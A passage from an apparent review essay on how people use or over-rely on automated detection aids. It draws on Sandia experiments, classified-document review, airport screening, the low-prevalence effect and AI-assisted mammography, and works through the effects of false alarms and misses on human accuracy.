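The experts' resistance to wrong output is the most encouraging result in the Sandia research, but it comes from the smallest group of participants. "No worse than unaided" means that the researchers found no reliable drop, and a study of so few people can easily miss a real one. If ten experts had each judged eight false alarms and were right 85% of the time without the aid, chance alone could shift the difference between aided and unaided accuracy by about 11 points in either direction, so a real loss of ten points could go unnoticed.

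The two groups may also have differed in motivation. The experts worked on the study's subject at the laboratory that ran it, while the novices did paid piecework on Mechanical Turk, so some of the experts' advantage may come from trying harder. The researchers did not test the online workers' knowledge, but called them novices on the assumption that few had worked with the nuclear fuel cycle.

The expert chart also shows only one bar for all wrong output on photographs that contain a tower. If that bar includes combined errors, lucky answers could have raised it and hidden some of the harm from misses. This matters less for false alarms, because accepting the box is always wrong.

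Mistakes by a detection aid also affected professionals in another field, airport security. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) had 112 certified screeners check bags with a simulated explosives detector that was right on 91% of bags, and analysed the results of 99 of them. Some bags held a knife or a gun, and for some screeners the detector put a red frame around a harmless part of such a bag. These screeners missed more knives than those whose detector made only false alarms on harmless bags. A screener who mistook the framed object for a bomb would still have been correct to reject the bag, so the scores may understate the harm. The screeners' expertise let them judge what was inside the frame but did not guarantee that they would search the rest of the bag.

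### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

An earlier experiment tested whether a different kind of knowledge protects people. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults a 22-question quiz, half on mathematics and logic and half on machine learning. The participants then did two tasks that are hard for most people. In one, they distinguished between similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars or beavers and marmots. In the other, they judged which of two photographs showed the larger crowd.

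The advice came from real image-recognition models. The models were right 72% to 93% of the time, depending on the type of picture, but the researchers chose the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong. Participants saw no recommendation for some types of picture.

| Task | Unaided | With right advice | With wrong advice | Overall with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar animals | 59% | 91% | 22% | 56% |
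| Crowd sizes | 72% | 90% | 35% | 63% |

The last column is the average of the two before it. With advice that was right half the time, people did slightly worse than unaided on the animals and nine points worse on the crowds. In the letter search, people with an aid that was right half the time scored well above what they would have scored by copying it. The results probably differ because a T is easy to confirm once somebody looks at it, whereas a person who can't count a crowd can't check the model's answer either.

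Participants were better at crowds, where they were right 72% of the time unaided, than at animals, and they rejected more of the wrong advice about crowds. But wrong advice lowered their scores by 36 points from the unaided level on both tasks. These results complicate the idea that people resist bad advice on tasks they are better at.

The researchers sorted people into five groups by their quiz scores. The 19 people who scored highest on machine learning, all of whom were also good at mathematics, did slightly better with wrong advice than three of the other four groups, though they still followed a good deal of it. Without advice, the five groups were about equally accurate, so this advantage must have come from knowing more about models, from general mathematical skill, or from some habit of mind that goes with them, rather than from knowing more about jaguars.

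Some participants also watched short videos about the model, including one that gave its estimated probabilities for the question they were answering. The videos tended to make people follow the model's advice more, even when it was wrong. For a few animal pictures, the video showed that the model had assigned very low and nearly equal probabilities to both answers, which should have been a warning. On these pictures, people with high mathematics scores rejected the wrong advice more often if they had watched the video, while people with low scores rejected it less often, but most of these differences were not statistically significant.

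Knowing how to recognise an object and knowing how models fail cannot replace each other. Sandia's experts could recognise the object in the box, and they did about as well with the box as without it. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, the best-informed people knew how such models fail but often could not tell which failure they were looking at.

### The claim that wrong output does no harm

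In a slide summarising this research, Gastelum and colleagues wrote that incorrect output doesn't hurt performance in the letter search, and that experts looking at towers follow a similar pattern. Matzen made the same comparison in her 2022 talk. But a year earlier, the team had reported that people were significantly less accurate in the letter search when the aid left targets unmarked.

The slide is right about false alarms from an 80% aid, since people rejected 97% of them. But when the aid missed a target in Experiment 2, people did five to seven points worse than without it, depending on which unaided figure is used. That loss is easy to overlook on a chart that runs from 0 to 1, particularly beside the much larger losses among tower novices. The slide's claim also fits the results for misses in the team's 2020 experiment with boxes, heat maps and text, but that aid was so poor that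 participants had little reason to relax when it marked nothing.

The claim is wrong as a general statement. In Experiments 3 to 5, ordinary online workers with an 80% aid found 20% to 43% of the targets it missed, far below the unaided rate, although some workers were probably not trying. It would be more accurate to say that a false box from a fairly good aid does little harm to people who can easily check it.

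The experts behaved most like the people in the letter search in their response to false boxes. They seem to have done better than the letter searchers on unmarked targets, because they found about as many towers as they did unaided. It is unknown whether that would hold in a larger group or with an aid that was right 95% of the time.

### More false alarms in exchange for fewer misses

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to lower a model's threshold so that it also marks doubtful objects. They intend this advice for novices as well as experts, even though both kinds of error hurt novices in the tower task.

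Their case is good for experts, who can dismiss a false box at a glance. For novices, it depends on whether someone else checks their findings. Gastelum and colleagues expect an analyst who thinks she has found something to show it to a senior colleague, who can reject false alarms and teach her in the process. A photograph in which neither the model nor the analyst noticed anything would not get this second check. This argument is plausible, but the participants in these experiments worked alone, so the experiments do not show how many false alarms a second person would catch or whether novices would learn from the corrections.

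The advice would also cost more in practice, where targets are rare. Suppose that an agency has 100,000 satellite images and that 20 of them show an undeclared facility. These are invented numbers for two settings of the same model:

| Setting | Facilities marked | False alarms | Marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 of 20 | 1,000 | 1 in 64 |
| Lenient | 19 of 20 | 10,000 | 1 in 527 |

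Checking the extra 9,000 false alarms would take 150 hours at a minute each, which is time worth spending to find three hidden nuclear facilities. The bigger risk is that an analyst who has dismissed 500 boxes in a row will dismiss the next one too. Huegli and colleagues describe this as the well-established "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore alarms that are usually false. Gastelum and colleagues warn against so many false alarms that users stop responding. In 2020, they planned to measure what ratio of misses to false alarms users would tolerate, but their experiments do not show at what point users stop responding.

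A lower threshold may also turn some misses into combined errors. If the model still misses a facility but now marks a grain silo in the same image, the analyst may inspect the silo, reject it and move on. Huegli's screeners missed more knives when their aid made this kind of error. To test whether a lower threshold helps, developers should therefore count the real facilities analysts find and require them to point to each one.

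### Fitting the aid to the person

The symposium paper also recommends matching the model to the user, with more accurate models for people working on something unfamiliar. Novices who can't judge the contents of a box have to rely on the model being right. This recommendation qualifies the team's advice, based on the letter search, that developers should settle for reasonable accuracy.

The tower experiment supports the idea that novices and experts have different needs, but it does not test the remedy, because both groups used an aid with the same accuracy. A more accurate aid could also make the remaining errors harder to catch. In the letter search, people accepted more false boxes from the 95% aid than from the 50% aid, even though they could check the boxes themselves. Novices who can't check an aid's answers would be even less likely to notice a rare mistake.

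Deciding who counts as a novice is also difficult. Gastelum and colleagues point out that a safeguards analyst with years of experience may behave like a novice when she meets an unfamiliar technology. An agency would therefore have to match the aid to an analyst's knowledge of each type of object rather than to her job title. Asking people how much they know may not work either. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, the group that scored lowest of three on machine-learning knowledge contained the most self-described machine-learning experts. A short test on photographs whose contents are already known would be a better guide, and it would also show whether an analyst is accurate enough to benefit from overruling the aid.

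## Reviewing documents for classified content

A nuclear expert can see at a glance that a box around a smokestack is a false alarm. Experts who check documents for classified content can't dismiss false alarms that quickly, because a sensitive sentence looks much like the harmless ones around it and may be anywhere in a long text.

Derivative classifiers are technical specialists who decide whether a document contains information that the government has already ruled classified. They are called "derivative" because they apply earlier rulings and do not make new ones. They compare the document with a classification guide, which lists the rules for a subject such as a particular weapon, and then give the document a level (how sensitive it is) and a category (what type of information it holds).

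In an invented example, a classification guide lists a casing's material as unclassified but its thickness as secret. A report might never state the thickness but give the casing's weight on page 4 and its outer dimensions on page 60, which is enough for a reader to work out the thickness. A reviewer who misses this may release a secret, which is a more serious mistake than marking a harmless report as classified.

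### Excerpts and whole documents

The number of documents to review keeps growing, so software that suggests a classification could save time. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports two experiments run at Sandia on how such suggestions affect reviewers.

In the first, 14 people each read 24 excerpts of about ten lines on one weapon system. Sixteen of the excerpts were classified. Twelve excerpts came with a correct suggestion, six with a wrong one and six with none. The researchers rotated the excerpts among these conditions from person to person. Participants marked each excerpt as classified or unclassified and rated their confidence.

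The suggestions came in two styles. One imitated a machine-learning model that looks for telltale terms, and showed a score, a list of terms and highlights in the text. The other imitated a model built from the rules in the guide, and showed which rules the excerpt had triggered. Both showed the suggested label in red for classified or green for unclassified.

The second experiment was closer to the real job. Seven people read whole documents, from 1 to 113 pages long, alongside an interactive classification guide. They could click a triggered rule to jump to the passage that triggered it. The suggestions came from a working rule-based model. Of the eight suggestions planned for each person, two were wrong, both on classified documents. Participants worked at their own pace and finished between 5 and 14 of the 16 documents.

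| Condition | Accuracy | Time on correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts, right suggestion | d' higher than unaided | No reliable change | Higher than with wrong suggestions |
| Excerpts, wrong suggestion | d' lower than unaided | Longer on unclassified excerpts | Lower than with right suggestions |
| Documents, right suggestion | Doubled on classified documents, unchanged on others | 42% shorter on classified documents, unchanged on others | About the same as unaided |
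| Documents, wrong suggestion | No clear change | No clear change | Higher after accepting the suggestion than after rejecting it |

For security reasons, Stites and colleagues reported only changes from unaided accuracy, not the accuracy figures themselves. If correct suggestions doubled accuracy on classified documents, unaided reviewers could have been fully correct on at most about half of them. An answer counted as correct only if both the classification level and the category were right, and participants could not consult a colleague as they would at work.

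The second experiment found no harm from wrong suggestions, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy rose by an estimated 14%, with a confidence interval from a loss of 85% to a gain of 113%. The model's right and wrong suggestions were also for different documents, which may have differed in difficulty. The interactive guide may have helped people recover from the model's mistakes, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment is too small to show it.

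In the first experiment, the clearest harm came when the imitation machine-learning model labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified". Accuracy then fell by 25% from the unaided level (from 80% to 60%, for instance). It did not fall significantly when the rule-based version made the same mistake. The machine-learning version still displayed its score, terms and highlights, while the rule-based version displayed only the label. Stites and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the model provides more information with it.

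That may be right, but the two versions differed in more than the amount of information, and each person probably saw only two excerpts of each kind. The researchers also suggest that reviewers took the extra information as evidence that something classified was present, but that would have led them to call more of these excerpts classified, and they called fewer. Perhaps reviewers took a list of terms with a low score as the result of a finished check, but did the checking themselves when the sidebar was empty.

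### Confidence in accepted errors

An agency that can't have two people read everything might ask reviewers how sure they are and send only the doubtful cases to a second reader. This works if people are less sure when they are wrong. In the second experiment they generally were, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. The second reader would therefore tend to see documents on which the reviewer had caught the model's error, and to miss the classified documents that the reviewer had wrongly passed.

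This result rests on at most 14 decisions, because the seven participants each saw no more than two wrong suggestions, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They link the result to the rarity of model errors, but a quarter of the planned suggestions were wrong. In the first experiment, reviewers were less confident overall when the suggestion was wrong, which would give a second reader some warning.

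Still, even a sensible reviewer's confidence would probably behave this way. Suppose an aid is right on 900 of 1,000 documents, and a reviewer who reads them all independently is right on 80% of them, both where the aid is right and where it is wrong.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agrees with the aid | 720 documents, reviewer right | 20 documents, reviewer wrong |
| Reviewer disagrees with the aid | 180 documents, reviewer wrong | 80 documents, reviewer right |

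The reviewer is right on 97% of the documents where she and the aid agree (720 of 740), but on only 31% of those where they disagree (80 of 260). She therefore has good reason to feel sure when they agree and unsure when they don't, and her confidence can help decide which documents go to a second reader. If he gets the 260 disagreements, he can correct up to 180 of her mistakes, but he never sees the 20 documents on which she and the aid were both wrong. If she relies on the aid and accepts half of its 100 wrong suggestions, the second reader misses 50 errors.

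Other experiments give further reasons not to treat a reviewer's confidence as an independent check. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed. A reviewer's confidence rating may therefore partly reflect the model's score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised people's average confidence rating from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

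An agency could address this problem by also sending a second reader a random sample of the documents on which the first reviewer and the aid agreed, without showing the aid's suggestion. This would take more work than checking only the doubtful cases, but the sample would include some of the errors that the first reviewer had confidently accepted.

### Why text is harder to check than a picture

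Document review and the letter search both require a person to confirm or reject a suggestion, but the work involved is very different.

| | Letter search | Document review |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence lies | In one shape | In one or more passages, read together with a rule in the guide |
| Checking a suggestion that a target is present | Look inside the box | Read the marked passage and decide whether the rule applies |
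| Checking a suggestion that there is no target | Search ten shapes, which takes about five seconds | Read the whole document with the whole guide in mind |

A reviewer can confirm a correct "classified" suggestion by checking the marked passage. If it states the thickness of the casing, the document is classified whatever the other pages contain, though she may still have to read on in case something else calls for a higher level. No single passage can show that a document is unclassified. This difference may explain why correct suggestions saved so much time on classified documents and none on unclassified ones.

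Rejecting a false "classified" suggestion takes longer than confirming a true one, because the reviewer must also check that nothing else in the document is classified. That check takes only seconds in the letter search. In the first Sandia experiment, people took longer than usual to clear an unclassified excerpt labeled "classified". Stites and colleagues think the participants were reading closely to make sure it contained nothing classified.

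Highlights and links to the rules can make a passage almost as easy to find as a boxed letter, though understanding it still takes expertise. They don't help with a passage that the model overlooked. They also can't easily show evidence spread over several pages, such as the weight and dimensions of the casing, unless the model has connected the two. For the most dangerous error, a secret in a document labelled "unclassified", the only full check is to repeat the whole review, which removes the time saving that was the reason for using the aid.

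### Working analysts and newer aids

Sandia's experiments used aids from before 2023. Language models can now search records, answer questions and draft whole reports, but very few experiments have tested how well working intelligence or security analysts catch the models' errors. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 field studies that followed analysts at work but did not measure whether their decisions were right.

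In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency. The analysts' unit looks for sexual offences that the same person may have committed. A machine-learning tool ranked past crimes by how likely they were to be linked to a given offence and showed the top 20. The analysts completed 16 sessions with real case data while the researchers recorded their eye movements and mouse clicks.

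The analysts did a lot of checking. They looked most often at each crime's reference number, which they needed to look up the case in other databases. They also opened a table of the offenders' behaviour 279 times, nearly always to compare a single crime with the original offence. This table did not depend on the AI's predictions. When one of the tool's charts showed wrong data, participants pointed it out, and the researchers had to discard that part of the study. But one analyst opened the behaviour table only once in each of the last two sessions, for less than 20 seconds.

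Every list contained at least one crime that really was linked, but Woodhams and colleagues did not report how often the analysts found it, and the study had no group working without the tool. These analysts looked for evidence beyond the ranking, which is a good sign, but the study does not show whether they reached better conclusions. It also could not test what happens when the linked crime is ranked below the top 20 and the analyst has no entry to check.

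Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where mostly student analysts review alerts about possible intrusions. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an assistant based on a language model. It collected evidence from the centre's systems and drafted a report on each alert. For the last four months, a small group of experienced analysts had the option of using it. They reused its output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases, and the most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. The time estimate relies on the analysts' own accounts of how long the work took by hand.

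The researchers found that people used the assistant more when its output was easy to verify. The assistant laid out evidence in the same format as a manual report, and a later version added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. An analyst could then check a finding without repeating the lookup, which makes checking easier, much as a link to a passage does for a document reviewer. However, most alerts are harmless, so even an assistant that missed some real intrusions would usually be right. The high reuse rate also does not measure how carefully the analysts checked its reports.

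In the best controlled experiment, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned soldiers on a master's course in intelligence to work with or without AI tools, and analysed the results of 29. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria from 50 news articles. The 14 with AI search, summaries and name tagging averaged 18.2 points for their written answers, against 11.5 for the 15 with keyword search. The advantage was clearest on short factual questions, with no significant benefit on those that needed a longer argument. The assisted group was no more confident in its judgements, despite its higher scores.

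Two of the questions were trick questions, and the AI search answered both wrongly. One asked which other nations took part in a US air strike, when none had. The assisted group still scored higher on every question but one, so it must have outscored the other group on at least one of the trick questions. That is mildly encouraging, but two questions are far too few to measure how well people catch errors. One of the study's four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

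Other studies have not run the test that is needed. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, tested four Brazilian Air Force image analysts without an aid but have not yet tested them with one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, found that West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public when identifying military targets, but cadets are still in training. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a randomised trial in which a security assistant made people about 26% faster. The participants were 149 novices, and the company that sells the assistant ran the trial.

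Secrecy and small teams make such research difficult, but not impossible. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 32 US intelligence analysts. They judged 40 images before half an hour of training and 40 after, and their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. The analysts had no AI aid, but researchers could use a similar design to compare decisions made with and without one, and could plant errors to see how many the analysts catch.

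## Watching for rare targets in luggage and mammograms

More than half the images in Sandia's letter search contained a T, but people who search luggage or mammograms for a living rarely encounter a target. *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) reports that about one bag in 200,000 at US airport checkpoints contained a gun in 2018. In North American breast screening, there are likely to be three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and an aid can reduce or worsen this problem.

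### How rarity changes a search

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

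The leading explanation is that people adjust two thresholds when targets are rare. They quit sooner on an image that seems empty, and they want more evidence before they identify something as a target. Eye-tracking studies support the first change, since people searching for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion c moved towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger effects. The figure also can't separate a change in the threshold for reporting a target from a change in the threshold for ending the search.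 Somebody who quits early finds fewer targets but also has fewer chances to mistake something else for one, which looks like a change in c.

Becoming more reluctant is a sensible response to the odds if the aim is to be right as often as possible. For a searcher whose two bell curves are equally wide, the best criterion for that aim is:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

Here p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. The unaided letter searcher had a d' of 1.86. If only 1% of images held a T, her best c would be about 2.5, and she would find only about 6% of the Ts. She would be right on 99% of the images, the same as if she answered "no T" every time. Missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag, so an airport can't judge its screeners by the share of bags they get right.

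Feedback may lead people to pursue the wrong aim. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that an image contained no target. Screeners and radiologists seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the size of the effect in their jobs.

But the effect does occur at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists had missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work (about 30%, according to Kunar). Harder cases can't explain the difference because the images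 were the same, but readers may also have tried harder when they knew they were in a study.

### Rare targets and long watches

The prevalence effect is easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on. Researchers measure the prevalence effect by varying the share of targets while keeping time on task the same, and the decrement by comparing early and late performance while keeping the share the same. The distinction matters in practice because a rest break might help a tired screener but won't make guns any more common in the bags that follow.

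Traditional vigilance experiments also use brief signals, which a watcher can miss if their attention lapses. A mammogram or an X-ray of a bag stays on the screen until the viewer moves on, so results from watching a radar-like display may not apply to screening. US airport screeners have worked at the X-ray for no more than 30 minutes at a time. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues could not tell where that limit came from and proposed ways to test it.

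People who monitor a live display don't search separate images one at a time, so quitting a search early can't directly explain why they miss rare targets. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of search and attributed the misses to activation thresholds, roughly how strongly something must register before the watcher responds.

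### A thousand images and one T

Sandia's interest in rare targets came from guards who watch alarm consoles. Nearly every alarm at a secure site comes from wind, an animal or a faulty sensor, and the guard has to check them all. Speed, Woo and colleagues, in *Human Factors in Security*, imitated this with a letter search in which each image stood for an alarm. Student interns searched 1,000 images over about two and a half hours, with two short breaks. A T appeared in 500, 100, 10 or one of the images, depending on the group. The last image always held a T, so people in the one-target group searched 999 images without a T before reaching it.

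Only one of the 13 people in that group found the last T. About a third of people found it in the groups with 500 and 10 targets (four of 14 in one and five of 14 in the other). Nobody found it in the group with 100 targets, and the researchers could not explain why.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each person gave only one answer, about the last image, and the difference between one person in 13 and five in 14 could easily be due to chance. Everyone had also been searching for more than two hours by then, so low detection in any one group may reflect tiredness as well as rarity.

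Detection across the whole session was poor too. The researchers' slides, *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Woo and colleagues, 2018), cover 58 participants. Even those who were shown a T in every second image found only about half of the Ts. All the groups seldom raised false alarms and leaned strongly towards answering "no target". Detection may have been poor partly because each image disappeared after seven seconds. Unaided searchers in the later Sandia experiments had no time limit and found nearly three-quarters of the Ts.

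Speed and colleagues suggest that making guards clear every alarm may itself harm detection when nearly all the alarms are false. The experiment is consistent with that, but it had no comparison group that could skip some alarms. A follow-up with simulated videos of intruders was closer to the real job, but it had only 12 participants, none recruited as security professionals, and the intruders were too easy to spot.

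### Where an aid leaves the rare targets

A guard at an alarm console is checking an aid that is almost always wrong when it signals. A good screening aid creates a different problem, because it is almost always right when it doesn't. Suppose that 10,000 women have mammograms and 40 of them have cancer. An aid marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy images:

| Images | Number | With cancer | Rate |
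|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 40 | 1 in 250 |
| Marked | 1,032 | 36 | 1 in 29 |
| Unmarked | 8,968 | 4 | 1 in 2,242 |

The aid has in effect sorted the images into a small marked group, where cancer is fairly common, and a large unmarked group, where it is about nine times rarer than in the full set. If the radiologist responds to the prevalence in each group separately, she will search the unmarked images less thoroughly than she would have without the aid. She now has to watch for the aid's rare errors as well as for rare cancers, and each of the four unmarked cancers is both. A more accurate aid would leave even fewer cancers unmarked, but Matzen and colleagues found that people notice fewer of an aid's errors when it is very accurate.

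Luggage experiments suggest that people also make poor use of an aid's correct advice. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, had people look for a knife in X-ray images of bags, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared the aided scores with those people would achieve under different ways of combining their own judgement with the aid's. The scores came closest to the least efficient of these methods, following the aid on a random half of the bags and ignoring it on the rest.

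Someone who is right on 80% of bags alone would score 86.5% with that method, halfway between her own score and the 93% she could get by copying the aid. Performance was similar when the researchers changed how common knives were or the timing of the advice. An airport that installed such an aid would therefore get about half the improvement it might expect from the aid's accuracy. Telling screeners to obey the aid would not recover the rest, since they would then repeat all its misses.

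### Marks on mammograms

Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) long before the current generation of AI. These programs outlined areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer. US regulators approved them, and Kunar cites an estimate that they cost more than $400 million a year, but studies of their use in clinics found little benefit.

Laboratory work by the psychologist Trafton Drew and colleagues in Boston offered an explanation. They tracked people's eye movements during searches with a simulated aid built to resemble a good commercial system. People spent more time on the marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely. Drew said in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, a news report on the study, that people lost roughly as much on unmarked targets as they gained on marked ones.

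Kunar and colleagues found a similar pattern with mammograms. People detected more cancers than unaided searchers when the aid marked them, but missed many more when it marked the wrong place or nothing. In Kunar's 2022 experiments, students with a little training each searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that the researcher added. The simulated aid marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked healthy tissue in 20 of the other cancer images, and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy mammograms. As a result, 26% of the marked images contained cancer, compared with only 3% of the unmarked ones.

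When the marks appeared together with the mammogram, students in the second experiment missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers but 29% of cancers overall, so they must have missed around 40% or more of the cancers that the aid had not marked correctly. But students are a poor stand-in for radiologists. When they first saw a mammogram without marks, they took little more than a second on average to decide.

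*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
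|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures compare different mammograms rather than aided and unaided readings of the same ones, so some of the gap may come from cases that radiologists would have misjudged anyway. Suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the results directly to practice.

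*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did compare the same readers with and without an aid. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave the most reassuring rating in 19 of 30 readings without the aid, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both times. These experienced readers seem to have resisted false marks much as Sandia's nuclear experts did, but there were only a few of them, and the results on false marks don't show how they would respond to an aneurysm that the AI had missed.

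A rating may also understate the harm to a patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging saw wrong risk estimates. In 19% of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to fit the AI's estimate.

### A trial of 106,000 women

The best clinical evidence supports using AI in mammography screening, although these experiments alone might lead a hospital to avoid it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between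 screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Screening with AI detected many more extra cancers than it prevented from appearing between screenings. In a group where the usual screening detects 74 cancers and another 26 appear before the next screening, a 12% reduction would leave 23 to appear. If those 23 are the 19.5% that screening with AI missed, it must have detected about 95 cancers in a group of the same size. That is about 21 more cancers detected, but only about three fewer appearing between screenings. Many of the other 18 or so might have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and some may have grown too slowly ever to cause illness. The trial is strong evidence that AI helps find more cancers, but weaker evidence so far that it reduces the number that appear between screenings.

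The trial does not contradict the laboratory findings, because it measured how many cancers the whole screening system found, whether or not the AI had marked them. The laboratory studies measured what a reader does in the cases where the aid is wrong. These invented numbers, chosen to give totals close to the trial's, show how a reader can become worse at finding unmarked cancers and still find more cancers overall:

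| Of 100 cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85 that the AI marks | 66 | 76 |
| 15 that the AI does not mark | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 74 | 81 |

Because of the aid, three women miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have received, and ten others gain one. A trial measures the net gain of seven, while an experiment with many planted errors mostly shows the three missed diagnoses.

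Overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, Dratsch's very experienced radiologists would be right on about 71% of mammograms. With only one in 40, they would be right on about 81% if they behaved the same way. They might well follow wrong suggestions more readily if errors were that rare, but even if they followed every wrong suggestion, they would still be right on 80%.

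The AI in the Swedish programme showed radiologists its marks on the images and also gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists sorting examinations by risk as one of three possible roles for AI, along with replacing one of two radiologists and advising a radiologist during the reading. Sorting concentrates cancers in the high-risk list, which may make radiologists readier to call something suspicious, so the prevalence effect could have helped patients in Sweden. The trial's overall results can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the sorting.

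### Delayed marks and planted targets

Having people read the image before they see the aid's marks can help keep them from neglecting unmarked areas. US regulators required this for the older CAD programs. Some researchers objected that people would rely on the marks to catch what they missed, and an eye-tracking study found that people did cover less of the image in a first look when they knew that CAD would follow.

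In Kunar's second 2022 experiment, students missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were there from the start, and 21% when they gave an answer first, then saw the marks and answered again. Delaying the marks did not increase false alarms, but students missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11% against 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

The improvement may be smaller than it seems. It came from images where the aid had marked healthy tissue and the cancer was elsewhere, the combined error that also caused trouble in the letter search. Students answered again only about half a second after the marks appeared, so they probably did not search a second time. Some may have changed "absent" to "present" because of the misplaced mark, which counted as finding the cancer. Delaying the marks did not reliably help students find cancers that the aid left unmarked,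 which were the ones they missed most.

Letting people decide whether to see the marks had mixed results. In Kunar's first experiment, students asked for them on only 34% of images. They raised fewer false alarms than when the marks were always shown (17% vs. 30%) but missed more cancers (32% vs. 26%).

Another remedy is to plant targets so that they seem less rare. Airports in many countries already do this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners who spot it that it wasn't real. Managers use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

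In the first experiment, students looked for a T in 250 images, 25 of which contained one. Adding 50 images with a planted T, and showing people where it was after they answered, raised the share of real Ts they found. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, planting targets raised the share of real ones found from 68% to 76%, with no reliable increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often, but did not inspect more of the image.

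That explains the main limitation of the method. When every planted target was a T, people found no more of the real Os than before. Screeners at an airport that planted only handguns might therefore get better at finding handguns but not unfamiliar explosives. A hospital or airport with an aid would also need to plant some targets that the aid leaves unmarked, or its staff would mostly practise agreeing with the marks. Becker's experiments had no aid, so they did not test this.

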